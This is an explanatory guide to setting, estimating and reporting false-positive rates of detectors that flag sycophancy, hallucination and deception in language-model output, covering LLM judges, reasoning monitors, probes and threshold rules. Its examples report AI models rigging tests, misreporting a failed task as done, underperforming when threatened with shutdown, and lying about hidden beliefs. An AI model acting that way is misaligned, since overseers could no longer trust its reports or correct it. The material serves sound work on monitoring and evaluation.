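# False-positive rates of automated detectors of AI behaviour: how to set, estimate and report them

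## Detectors, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Language models write far more text than people can check, so developers and researchers use software to estimate how often that text flatters the reader, invents facts or misleads. A detector is any automated procedure that scores or labels a model's output for a particular behaviour. It flags an output when it classifies the behaviour as present. For example, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations and used one classifier to pick out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. A second classifier checked those conversations for sycophancy and flagged 9% of them.

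Every detector misses some outputs that show the behaviour and flags some that do not. The false-positive rate is the share of outputs without the behaviour that the detector flags. Without this rate, nobody can tell how many of the flags are mistakes when a classifier flags, say, 9% of outputs as sycophantic.

### What detectors look for

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual meaning of sycophancy as a model adapting its output to please the user even when the result is flawed or wrong. A detector needs something more like a rule. In *SyPS* (2026), the people who checked an automated judge marked a response as sycophantic if it uncritically endorsed the user's framing, but empathy alone did not count. Anthropic's classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise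 proportional to the merit of the idea and spoke frankly.

Even people applying such rules disagree about some cases. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) breaks sycophancy into a cue from the user, a shift of the answer towards that cue, and a resulting loss of quality. Three annotators applied this definition to 48 interactions, and pairs of them agreed on the final label 86% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. Some of a detector's apparent false positives will therefore be cases on which people also disagree.

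Hallucination is a looser term for output that is nonsensical, unfaithful to a source or false. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, treats a whole response as hallucinated if its meaning does not match a truthful answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) targets only confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, on identical instructions.

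Researchers use at least three definitions of deception and disagree about which behaviour should count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mean strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, study lying, which is making a false statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, disregard intent and check an agent's report against the record of what the agent did to see whether the report materially misleads the user. One of their agents had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. In one run the agent reported the failure. In another it created a text file with the original filename, sent that, and reported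 that the printable label was on its way.

A detector's false-positive rate depends on how the behaviour it is meant to detect is defined. If a detector flags an agent that misreports because it is honestly confused, Zhang and colleagues would count that as a true positive, but anyone looking for strategic misreporting would count it as a false positive.

### What detectors read

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether another model's output shows the behaviour. It returns a label or a grade. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as their judge. It receives the user's request, the full record of the agent's run and a comparison run without the pressure to mislead, and it votes three times on each run.

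A chain-of-thought monitor is also a language model, but it reads the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) prompted GPT-4o to monitor a model that was training on coding tasks and sometimes rigged the tests it was supposed to pass. The monitor caught far more of this rigging when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. Cooney and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro to rate its confidence that a model was lying from 0 to 10, and flagged scores of 8 or more. They chose that threshold by judgement rather than by tuning it on data.

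An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input rather than its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe learns from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers go with the behaviour. Since a probe can score every token, its designers have to decide how to combine the scores. Zhang and colleagues take the highest score in the run. One of the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested averages over the message. For another, they ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and use only the activations at the token where it answers yes or no.

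Uncertainty scores rely on the idea that a model that makes up an answer will give a different one next time. To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sample about ten answers to the same question, group those that entail one another, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simplest version, the score is −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*), where *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. The score is zero if all ten answers have the same meaning, and log 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two meanings. The method needs no labelled examples, but it misses errors that a model repeats consistently. It also produces false positives when the grouping step separates correct answers that differ only in detail. For example, a model correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Some of the further samples gave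 the full date and others only the year, so the grouping step counted them as different meanings and the method classed the correct answer as a confabulation.

The crudest detectors are word matchers, which search for set phrases and return yes or no. They can produce false negatives. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a keyword count of refusals in a hacking exercise, where some transcripts contained plain refusals but none of the keywords. Word matchers can also produce false positives. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example in which the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "FBI". A hallucination detector that required an exact match would flag this correct answer.

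Most of these procedures produce a score and raise a flag when it crosses a threshold. A judge that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, in effect, but it is set by the wording of the prompt, which makes it harder to adjust.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a sycophancy detector checks 1,000 responses, of which 50 are sycophantic. It flags 40 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950.

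| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophantic | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not sycophantic | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Two of the standard measures each use one row of the table. Recall (*R*), also known as sensitivity or the true-positive rate, is the share of sycophantic responses that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate (*F*) is the share of the other responses that it flags (19 of 950, or 2%). Medical writers more often quote specificity, which is one minus *F*, or 98% here.

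Precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the "Flagged" column, that is 40 of 59, or 68%. The flag rate (*q*) is the share of all responses that the detector flags, here 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%. The 9% in Anthropic's study is also a flag rate. The base rate (*p*) is the true share of sycophantic responses, here 5%. The flag rate and base rate are close in this example partly because the 10 misses offset 10 of the 19 false flags.

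The false-positive rate is the share of clean responses that the detector flags, and it is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the detector flags 19 of the 950 clean responses, a false-positive rate of 2%, but those 19 make up 32% of its 59 flags. A reader who takes "2% false positives" to mean that a flag is 98% likely to be correct has used the wrong denominator. The gap between the two percentages widens as the behaviour gets rarer.

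A detector can also have fairly high precision and a high false-positive rate. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that a sycophancy judge, checked against 50 human-labelled samples, had 78% accuracy, 83.33% precision and 80.65% recall. The only counts that fit those figures are 25 correct flags, 5 false flags, 6 misses and 14 acceptable responses left unflagged. So 17% of the judge's flags were wrong, but it flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable responses, or 26%. Precision was helped by the large share of sycophantic samples, 31 of the 50. In ordinary traffic, where most responses are presumably acceptable, the 26% false-positive rate would matter much more than the 83% precision.

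Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97.1% in the invented example (40 plus 931, out of 1,000), but a detector that never flags anything would score 95%. Balanced accuracy, which Cooney and colleagues use, is the average of recall and specificity. It gives the example detector 89% and the one that never flags 50%. Both measures combine the two kinds of error into one figure. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports 98.3% accuracy for its probes against 60.0–63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, on the paper's own test sets. These figures don't show whether the judge mostly missed sycophancy or mostly flagged it where there was none.

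All of these counts also depend on the unit of decision, which is what each flag applies to. The table uses a single response as the unit. Using a token, a turn or a whole conversation instead would change the rates.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the detector in the example gives each response a score from 0 to 100, and that the table shows what happens when it flags everything above 70. Nothing forces that choice. With a higher bar it flags less of everything, and with a lower bar more of everything:

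| Flag above | Sycophantic flagged (of 50) | Others flagged (of 950) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 30 | 5 | 60% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 70 | 40 | 19 | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 50 | 47 | 95 | 94% | 10% | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches seven more sycophantic responses but also adds 76 false flags. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged response. Changing the threshold can't reduce both misses and false flags at once, which would require a better detector.

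The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top-right corner, where it flags everything. A good detector's curve climbs steeply near the left edge, above the diagonal that a useless detector's curve follows.

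AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. The 50 sycophantic responses and 950 others form 47,500 such pairs, and AUROC is the share that the detector puts in the right order. A value of 0.5 means the detector ranks no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks perfectly. AUROC depends on the tasks and models tested as much as on the detection method. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over their tasks and models. Li and colleagues got values between 0.51 and 0.76 with other tasks, newer models and five samples per question.

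AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't show how a detector will perform at a particular threshold. Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe, which is meant to detect outright false claims by agents, has an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. There were only 37 such runs, so these recall figures are coarse. The false-positive rate is also measured per turn, while recall is measured per run. Since runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, the share of clean runs with at least one false flag is probably well above the nominal rate.

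AUROC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. Anyone monitoring heavy traffic would want to operate at a rate below 1%, but that range makes up only a hundredth of the average, so a detector could catch nothing there and still reach an AUROC of 0.99.

A threshold can also be wrong for the data it is applied to. When Cooney and colleagues tried an existing probe on models that they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, its median AUROC was 0.75, so the scores still carried some signal. But its balanced accuracy at the threshold they had fixed beforehand was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They also rechecked the original result for that probe design, a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting the error reduced recall at the same nominal rate to 73.2%.

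Measuring a false-positive rate requires no examples of the behaviour. The rate is the share of clean outputs that the detector flags, where "clean" means that someone has established, by means other than the detector, that the output doesn't show the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues used roughly this method, with no examples of lying, when they set the thresholds of their probes to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Recall is the share of real instances that the detector flags, so to measure it somebody has to find or provoke instances and be confident of their labels. This is laborious for sycophancy. For strategic deception, Smith and colleagues argue that the field currently lacks the examples, because labelling one requires knowing what a model believed and what it was trying to achieve. A deception detector can therefore have a well-measured false-positive rate even when its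 recall on the cases that worry people most is a guess.

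## Collecting clean outputs to test a detector on

A detector's measured false-positive rate depends heavily on which clean outputs are in the test set. A sycophancy detector may almost never flag recipes or bug fixes but still flag many replies in which a model agrees with a user who is right. Both kinds of reply are clean, so whoever assembles the test set can change the measured rate substantially by choosing how many of each to include, even if the detector stays the same.

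### Sources of clean outputs

The easiest clean outputs to collect are replies to ordinary requests that have nothing to do with the behaviour. A model has little occasion to flatter or deceive anyone when it translates a menu or sorts a spreadsheet, so testers can treat these replies as clean without checking each one. (This does not work for hallucination, since a model can invent a fact in any reply.) A detector that flags many of these replies is badly flawed, but a low rate is much less informative, because the detector may flag far more near misses, which are clean outputs that resemble the behaviour. Suppose a sycophancy detector flags 0.1% of unrelated replies but 15% of replies that rightly agree with a user, and a tenth of the clean replies in real use are of the agreeing kind. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 15%, or about 1.6%, sixteen times the rate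 on unrelated replies. A test set without near misses therefore understates the false-positive rate.

Clean outputs can be brought closer to the behaviour by collecting both from the same questions. For one of their test sets, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They had it answer each question twice, once with standing instructions that encouraged honesty and once with instructions that encouraged lying. This gave about 5,000 answers, using 64 instructions of each kind. Because both halves use the same questions, a detector can't do well by recognising the topic. It could still do well by recognising the instruction to lie, if it has access to that text, and honest answers to easy trivia are not easily mistaken for anything else.

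Cooney and colleagues' other test sets have harder controls. They fine-tuned models to act on a hidden belief, for example that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. As controls, they asked the same model whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The truthful answer is that it has no such information, which looks very much like the lie. A detector that had only learned to react to denials would flag both.

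To collect clean outputs from an agent, testers can run the same task without the pressure to mislead. Zhang and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on neutral turns of this kind. But removing the pressure also removes the text that created it, such as a deadline or a threat. A detector that responds to threats in the prompt would therefore appear to work on these runs, so the clean set also needs runs in which the model reported honestly under pressure.

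Having people check an output against a source gives the best evidence that it is clean. This takes a lot of work, so sets of checked outputs are usually small, and they tend to favour questions with short answers that are easy to check.

Sampled production traffic contains near misses in their natural proportions, and it is the population that matters to most operators. Even without labels, its flag rate can put an upper bound on the false-positive rate. The flag rate *q* is an average of recall *R* and the false-positive rate *F*, weighted by the proportion *p* of real cases: *q* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*. *F* therefore can't exceed *q* as long as the detector flags real cases at least as often as clean ones. Anthropic's sycophancy classifier had a flag rate of 9%, so its false-positive rate on the same conversations was therefore at most 9%. Estimating the rate itself requires labelling a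 sample, and the near misses are the hardest to label.

| Behaviour | Near miss | What makes it look like the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A correct answer, hedged | Hedging reads like a failure to answer |
| Hallucination | A correct answer in other words, or with less detail | It doesn't match the reference answer |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a user who is right | The wording is the same as in undue agreement |
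| Sycophancy | A change of answer after the user supplies evidence | The answer moves towards the user's view |
| Sycophancy | A change of answer by chance | The answer sometimes lands on the user's view |
| Deception | An agent that fails and says so | The task went wrong and the report mentions it |
| Deception | Role play | The character says false things |
| Deception | Sincere error | The statement is false |

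### Correct answers that look like hallucinations

Hallucination is the easiest of the three behaviours to check, because many questions have a reference answer. Automatic labels still go wrong on near misses. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label a large number of answers. The model compares each answer with the reference. If it finds a hallucination, it checks the answer again using its own knowledge. If the second check finds the answer correct, they drop it from the dataset.

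Fujikawa and Sato checked this procedure on 2,000 answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with human labels. The procedure discarded 147 of them. Of the remaining 1,853, people had marked 980 as correct, and the judge flagged 83 of those as hallucinations, a false-positive rate of 8.5%. These 83 were typically factually right but hedged or incompletely phrased. The judge missed 4 of the 873 answers that people had marked as incorrect.

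The 8.5% is the judge's false-positive rate after the second look has removed some of its mistakes. The first look had called all 147 discarded answers hallucinations. Without the second look, the false-positive rate would have been 8.5% if people had marked none of those answers as correct, and 20% (230 of 1,127 correct answers) if they had marked all of them as correct. Anyone who copies the judge but leaves out the second look can therefore expect a rate between 8.5% and 20%.

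Discarding responses also affects the detectors that Fujikawa and Sato go on to test. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it removed 18% to 25% of the responses, depending on the model and the split. The two checks disagreed on these responses, many of which are presumably correct answers in an awkward form. Removing answers with doubtful labels is sensible when training a detector, but in a test set it removes many of the clean outputs that a detector is most likely to flag.

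Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) deliberately built near misses in *Refusing the Impossible*. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy, such as one to use serde_ultra, a Rust package that doesn't exist. They added 91 solvable controls, each made by minimally editing an impossible request, for example by replacing the invented package with a real one. The controls share the phrasing and programming languages of the impossible requests, so a judge can't tell the two apart by style.

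Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, which was given the request, the reply and a note on why the request was impossible. They also labelled 138 replies by hand. They marked 52 as correct, and the judge labelled 5 of those (just under 10%) as hallucinations. It labelled 3 hallucinations as refusals. Most disagreements concerned solvable controls in which the model had used a real package but invented part of its interface, such as the method Jose.JWS.sign in the package jose.

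That description seems to conflict with the human labels. A reply that calls a nonexistent method is a hallucination under the paper's definition, so at least some of the five apparent false positives may be correct flags on replies that people labelled too leniently.

A solvable request doesn't guarantee a clean reply. The 17 models in the study gave 1,547 replies to the solvable control requests, and about 5% of these were labelled "hallucination". MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the impossible requests, made up two Java standard library methods when asked for something that ordinary Java can do. A tester who assumed that every reply to a control was clean would count a flag on that reply as a false positive.

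### Agreement, evidence and chance

Tests for sycophancy often ask a question, have the user object or offer an opinion, and count how often the model changes its answer. Some of these changes are improvements. SycEval, a benchmark that scripts objections of increasing strength, separates "progressive" shifts, from wrong to right, from "regressive" shifts, from right to wrong. *PARROT* (2025) summarises SycEval's results as overall sycophancy near 58%, with most shifts progressive. Most of that 58% would therefore not count as sycophancy under a definition that requires the answer to get worse.

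A model that replaces a wrong answer with the user's correct one only because the user insisted has still deferred to the user, so progressive shifts can't be assumed to be clean outputs. Justified agreement is easier to defend as clean when the model gave the correct answer before it heard the user's view.

*BASIL* (2025) points out that a message meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence, in which case changing the answer is a rational update rather than sycophancy. For example, a model should reconsider a dose if the user objects to it and quotes the packaging. Testers can separate these cases by scripting objections without evidence in one group and objections with real evidence in another.

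A model can also change its answer by chance when it is asked the same question twice with no objection in between. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows this by asking each question on its own, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. Two of the four rates of change it reports cover changes that deference can't explain, where a model switches to a wrong answer after hearing the right one, or to the right answer after hearing a wrong one. A simpler baseline is to ask the question again without any opinion. If 12% of correct answers turn wrong after a wrong opinion and 5% turn wrong on plain repetition, then about five in every twelve of the changes would have happened anyway, though nobody can tell from a single changed answer whether it is one of them.

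Chance changes of answer should occur mostly on questions the model is unsure about. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that models switch more often as their sampled answers become more varied, though they also switch fairly often when the samples all agree. One remedy is to drop the uncertain questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and keeps only those the model answers correctly both in the original order and with the options swapped. A changed answer is then much less likely to be due to chance, but the test set leaves out the questions on which people most need a detector to tell deference from doubt.

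Another remedy is to sample each question repeatedly. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers per question in each condition and recorded the share that followed the user. Details of the script also had large effects. When the objection named a specific answer instead of only doubting the model's, the share of replies that matched the user's claim rose by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of objection. Moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 8 in another, on the same 36 questions. Near misses collected with a single script may therefore be peculiar to that script, so a clean set should vary the wording.

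Word matching also introduces labelling errors. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, labelled replies as sycophantic using lists of agreeing and disagreeing words. In one of their test questions, the user insists that the Greek letter between kappa and mu is epsilon. The model replied that the letter that comes "right after Kappa" is lambda. This contradicts the user, but the reply counted as sycophantic because "right" is on the list of agreeing words and the reply contains no disagreeing ones. Simhi and colleagues checked 900 labels by hand, covering hallucination and refusal as well as sycophancy, and found 6.5% of them wrong. That error rate is tolerable for comparing large groups of replies but far too high for a set meant to measure a false-positive rate of 1%.

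### Labelling lies

The largest attempt to collect lies together with comparable honest answers shows how these problems accumulate. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) wanted lies that models had produced themselves rather than lies written for them. They devised 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models.

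The basic method is to ask a question neutrally, record the answer as the model's belief, and then ask again under pressure. If the new answer conflicts with the first, it becomes a candidate lie. In one setting, a chess program is told that it will be shut down permanently if its rating rises above a limit, and then has to choose between a winning move and a weaker one. In another, the model has learned from examples that a star marks the correct option. It picks a starred wrong answer and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. In a sycophancy setting, the user states a wrong opinion. A "self-sycophancy" setting tests whether a model judges a message differently when the message appears to be its own.

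Hopkins and colleagues first took their labels from signals such as a drop in performance under pressure or a rise in agreement after a hint. When they read the transcripts, many of the labels looked wrong, so they gave GPT-5 the transcripts and the ground truth and had it judge them again. About 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, 46% changed, which means the original label matched GPT-5's verdict only 54% of the time.

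Sycophancy was affected most because the original labels were based on changed answers. Adding a hint to a prompt sometimes changes the answer at random, in either direction. The labelling rule counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophantic, so roughly half of these random changes became positives. Hopkins and colleagues think that many of the original positives arose this way. A good detector that ignores such a change is then scored with a false negative, while a poor detector that flags any agreement is scored as correct.

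The new labels are probably better, but the evidence for them is limited. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 after comparing five judges with one human annotator on 5 to 10 examples per category. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on six of ten games examples and all ten sycophancy examples, though even ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of around 70%. The instructions given to GPT-5 are also somewhat inconsistent, since they list any factually incorrect statement as a kind of lie but elsewhere exclude honest mistakes. Hopkins and colleagues write that they "find it difficult to trust even our best labels".

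They then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family on the data to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on held-out types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on one type of lie helped with another when the two were superficially similar. Training on a task where models denied an ability helped with chess, where they also pretended to be weak, but training on factual lies didn't help with role play.

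Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a sycophancy detector trained in this way learns patterns of agreement, and that one trained on feigned weakness learns denials of ability. If so, the first should also flag justified agreement, and the second should also flag truthful denials. Testing on chat about recipes would not expose these errors, because such chat contains little of either. The published results don't show whether the detectors make them, since they give AUROC on sets that are half lies and no false-positive rate on near misses.

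### Whether anyone can label strategic deception

Smith and colleagues argue that noisy labels are not the only difficulty with strategic deception, because a reflex can produce the same words as a strategy. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Likewise, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably acquired a reflex rather than a strategy for deceiving her. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to vary the circumstances, for instance by making the owner visibly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

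Role play is a second obstacle. One scenario in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would score the reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction, and an author who writes a lie for a character isn't lying to the reader. When they asked several Google models directly, most judged MASK's prompts much less plausible as real instructions than a control set of prompts from actual developers.

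A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt really altered the model's view of its identity, then its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines their method, which assumes that the belief recorded under a neutral prompt stays the same under the pressured one.

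The problem is milder for researchers who study animals, because they know roughly what an animal wants and can infer what it believes from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and a model that only chats takes no actions that researchers could compare with its words.

One reply is to aim for something easier, such as the lies that Cooney and colleagues study. Smith and colleagues accept that knowing falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but note that mistakes, role play and altered beliefs make the labels for them uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids claims about belief, but it can't distinguish a scheming agent from a confused one.

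Another reply is to find better evidence of what the model believes. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide a belief reveal it in their written reasoning and act on it in unrelated tasks. One of them, asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, chose the feminine forms because it took the user to be a woman. When asked directly, it reasoned that it should deny knowing the user's gender, and did so. This is much stronger evidence of a lie than a pair of conflicting answers. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is somewhat circular, because only lies that researchers can already detect somewhere will enter the test set. This affected their own results. The monitor that read the models' reasoning did best, partly because they had selected models whose beliefs were legible in that reasoning.

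The argument affects false-positive rates less, because people can agree that an accurate translation of a bakery anecdote is clean without knowing the model's goals. Only the near misses are uncertain, and they depend on how "clean" is defined. A tester can decide whether a lie told in character counts as clean and report that decision with the result. Honest but clumsy speech requires a similar decision. *WOLF* (2025), which has language models play the party game Werewolf, allows for villagers who hedge or misstate facts in ways that look deceptive, although their role gives them no reason to lie.

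### A labelling procedure

The following steps would avoid most of the problems above.

1. Write down the definition before looking at any of the detector's verdicts, and include a ruling on each near miss in the table. The rulings should not contradict one another, as the definitions given to GPT-5 did on honest mistakes.

2. Draw the sample without using the detector's scores. A random sample of real traffic will contain few near misses, so collect extra ones separately and keep them as a group of their own, with a separate false-positive rate. Mixing them into the main sample would make the overall rate depend on how many the tester happened to add.

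3. Have at least two people label each output without seeing the detector's verdict. Gupta and colleagues had four annotators label 48 replies in this way to check their judge. The judge's agreement with the majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance), was 0.70, and the annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.63. Without the second figure, a reader might blame the judge for disagreements that people also have.

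4. Settle disagreements between the people who labelled, still without the detector's verdict. Dasu and colleagues labelled blind at first but then re-examined every case in which the judge disagreed with them. Such a review can correct real mistakes. But because it leaves alone the cases in which person and judge made the same mistake, it can only bring the human labels closer to the judge's. Anyone who does it should also re-examine a random sample of the agreements.

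5. Keep a class for outputs that remain unclear, and state how the calculation treats them. Suppose that people label 1,000 outputs and find 900 clean, 40 that show the behaviour and 60 unclear, and that the detector flags 9 of the clean outputs and 18 of the unclear ones. Leaving out the unclear outputs gives a false-positive rate of 9 in 900, or 1.0%. Counting them as clean gives 27 in 960, or 2.8%. Both figures are defensible, and a reader who sees only one of them needs to know which it is.

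## Choosing the threshold

After a detector has scored a set of clean outputs, its operator can use one of several rules to choose a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate near a target, such as 1%. Stricter rules set a higher threshold, in case the clean outputs in the sample happened to score low.

### Rules for a fixed target

Suppose a detector has scored 1,000 clean outputs and the target false-positive rate is 1%. The simplest rule sets the threshold at the 990th smallest score, the empirical quantile, so that 10 outputs score above it. Cooney and colleagues used roughly this rule for their probes. It gives a rate of exactly 1% on the sample but a slightly higher expected rate on new outputs. The 1,000 scores divide the scale into 1,001 intervals, and a new clean output is equally likely to land in any of them. Eleven of those intervals lie above the threshold, so the expected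 false-positive rate is 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

The conformal rule corrects for this. With *n* clean scores and a target of α, it sets the threshold at the score whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st smallest score. Ten of the 1,001 intervals lie above it, so a new clean output exceeds it with a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. A 1% target requires at least 99 clean scores, because with fewer the rank is greater than *n*.

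The conformal guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample can give a false-positive rate above the target. If the threshold is the 991st of 1,000 scores, the true rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.6% in nine samples out of ten, and it exceeds 1% in about 46% of samples. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance to an operator who draws one sample, sets the threshold and runs the detector for a year.

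Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, give a stricter rule, which keeps the true rate under the target with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly 1% of all clean outputs would exceed. If the operator's threshold leaves *k* of the sampled outputs above it, it is too low only when *k* or fewer of the sampled outputs exceed the ideal one. The number that exceed the ideal one follows a binomial distribution, so

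P(true rate > α) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from 0 to *k*.

For 1,000 clean outputs and a 1% target, this probability is 2.9% when *k* is 4 and 6.6% when *k* is 5. The rule therefore allows at most 4 clean outputs above the threshold, so the threshold is the 996th smallest score. The rule also requires at least 299 clean outputs. With fewer, even a threshold above every score in the sample is too low more than 5% of the time, because 0.99^*n* first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 299.

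For a 1% target, the rules let the following numbers of sampled clean outputs score above the threshold:

| Clean outputs | Empirical quantile | Conformal | Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | Not possible |
| 300 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 49 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 83 |

The extra confidence lowers recall. With 1,000 clean outputs, the Neyman-Pearson threshold gives an average false-positive rate of only 0.5%, so the detector misses cases it could have caught within the 1% limit. With 10,000 clean outputs, the average rises to 0.84%, so collecting more of them raises recall without changing the detector.

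Very low targets need much larger samples. For a target of 0.1%, the conformal rule needs at least 999 clean outputs and the Neyman-Pearson rule 2,995. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set the threshold of an activation probe on about 300 validation examples. At a threshold that flagged no truthful example in that set, the probe still caught 50–60% of the lies. On a much larger dataset, the false-positive rate at 50% recall was about 0.1%. They could not use the small set to choose a stricter threshold, and they estimate that doing so would take thousands of examples.

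None of these rules assumes anything about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that assigns scores at random can meet a 1% target by flagging a random 1% of outputs. But the conformal and Neyman-Pearson guarantees do assume that the clean sample resembles the clean outputs the detector will score in use. The Neyman-Pearson calculation also treats the sampled outputs as independent, but 1,000 replies made up of 50 replies to each of 20 prompts may carry little more information than 20 independent replies.

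Researchers must also set the threshold on clean outputs that they did not use to train or choose the detector. A probe tends to give low scores to the clean examples in its training data, so a threshold set on them will be too low for new outputs. A similar but smaller error occurs when a researcher tries ten judge prompts on one clean set and keeps the one that flags the fewest outputs.

### How many false flags to allow

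The rules above take the 1% target as given. To choose a target sensibly, the operator needs to know how much recall increases with each additional false positive. Cundy and Gleave measured this on DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive if the earlier context directly contradicts it. In one example, the model is a smartphone app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

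As the allowed false-positive rate rose from 0 to 25%, the probe's recall rose from 35% to 99.8%. Most of that gain came by 1%. Recall was about 68% at an allowed rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%, so raising the rate from 1% to 25% added less than 9 percentage points. The 35% figure is unreliable because a threshold that flags none of the truthful answers in the validation set depends only on the highest score among them.

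A fixed false-positive budget is the natural choice when a flag affects the person whose output is flagged, for example by blocking a reply. The budget limits the share of clean outputs affected, whatever the base rate, but it doesn't limit the number of flags. At 100,000 clean replies a day, a 1% budget allows 1,000 false flags, which would take reviewers about 83 hours to read at five minutes each.

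If the reviewers can only read 200 replies a day, the operator can instead flag the 200 highest scores out of each day's 100,000. This needs no labels and keeps the false-positive rate to about 0.2% at most, because no more than 200 flags can be wrong. However, the number of flags stays the same when the behaviour becomes more common. If 1,000 of the day's replies are sycophantic, even a perfect detector would find only a fifth of them.

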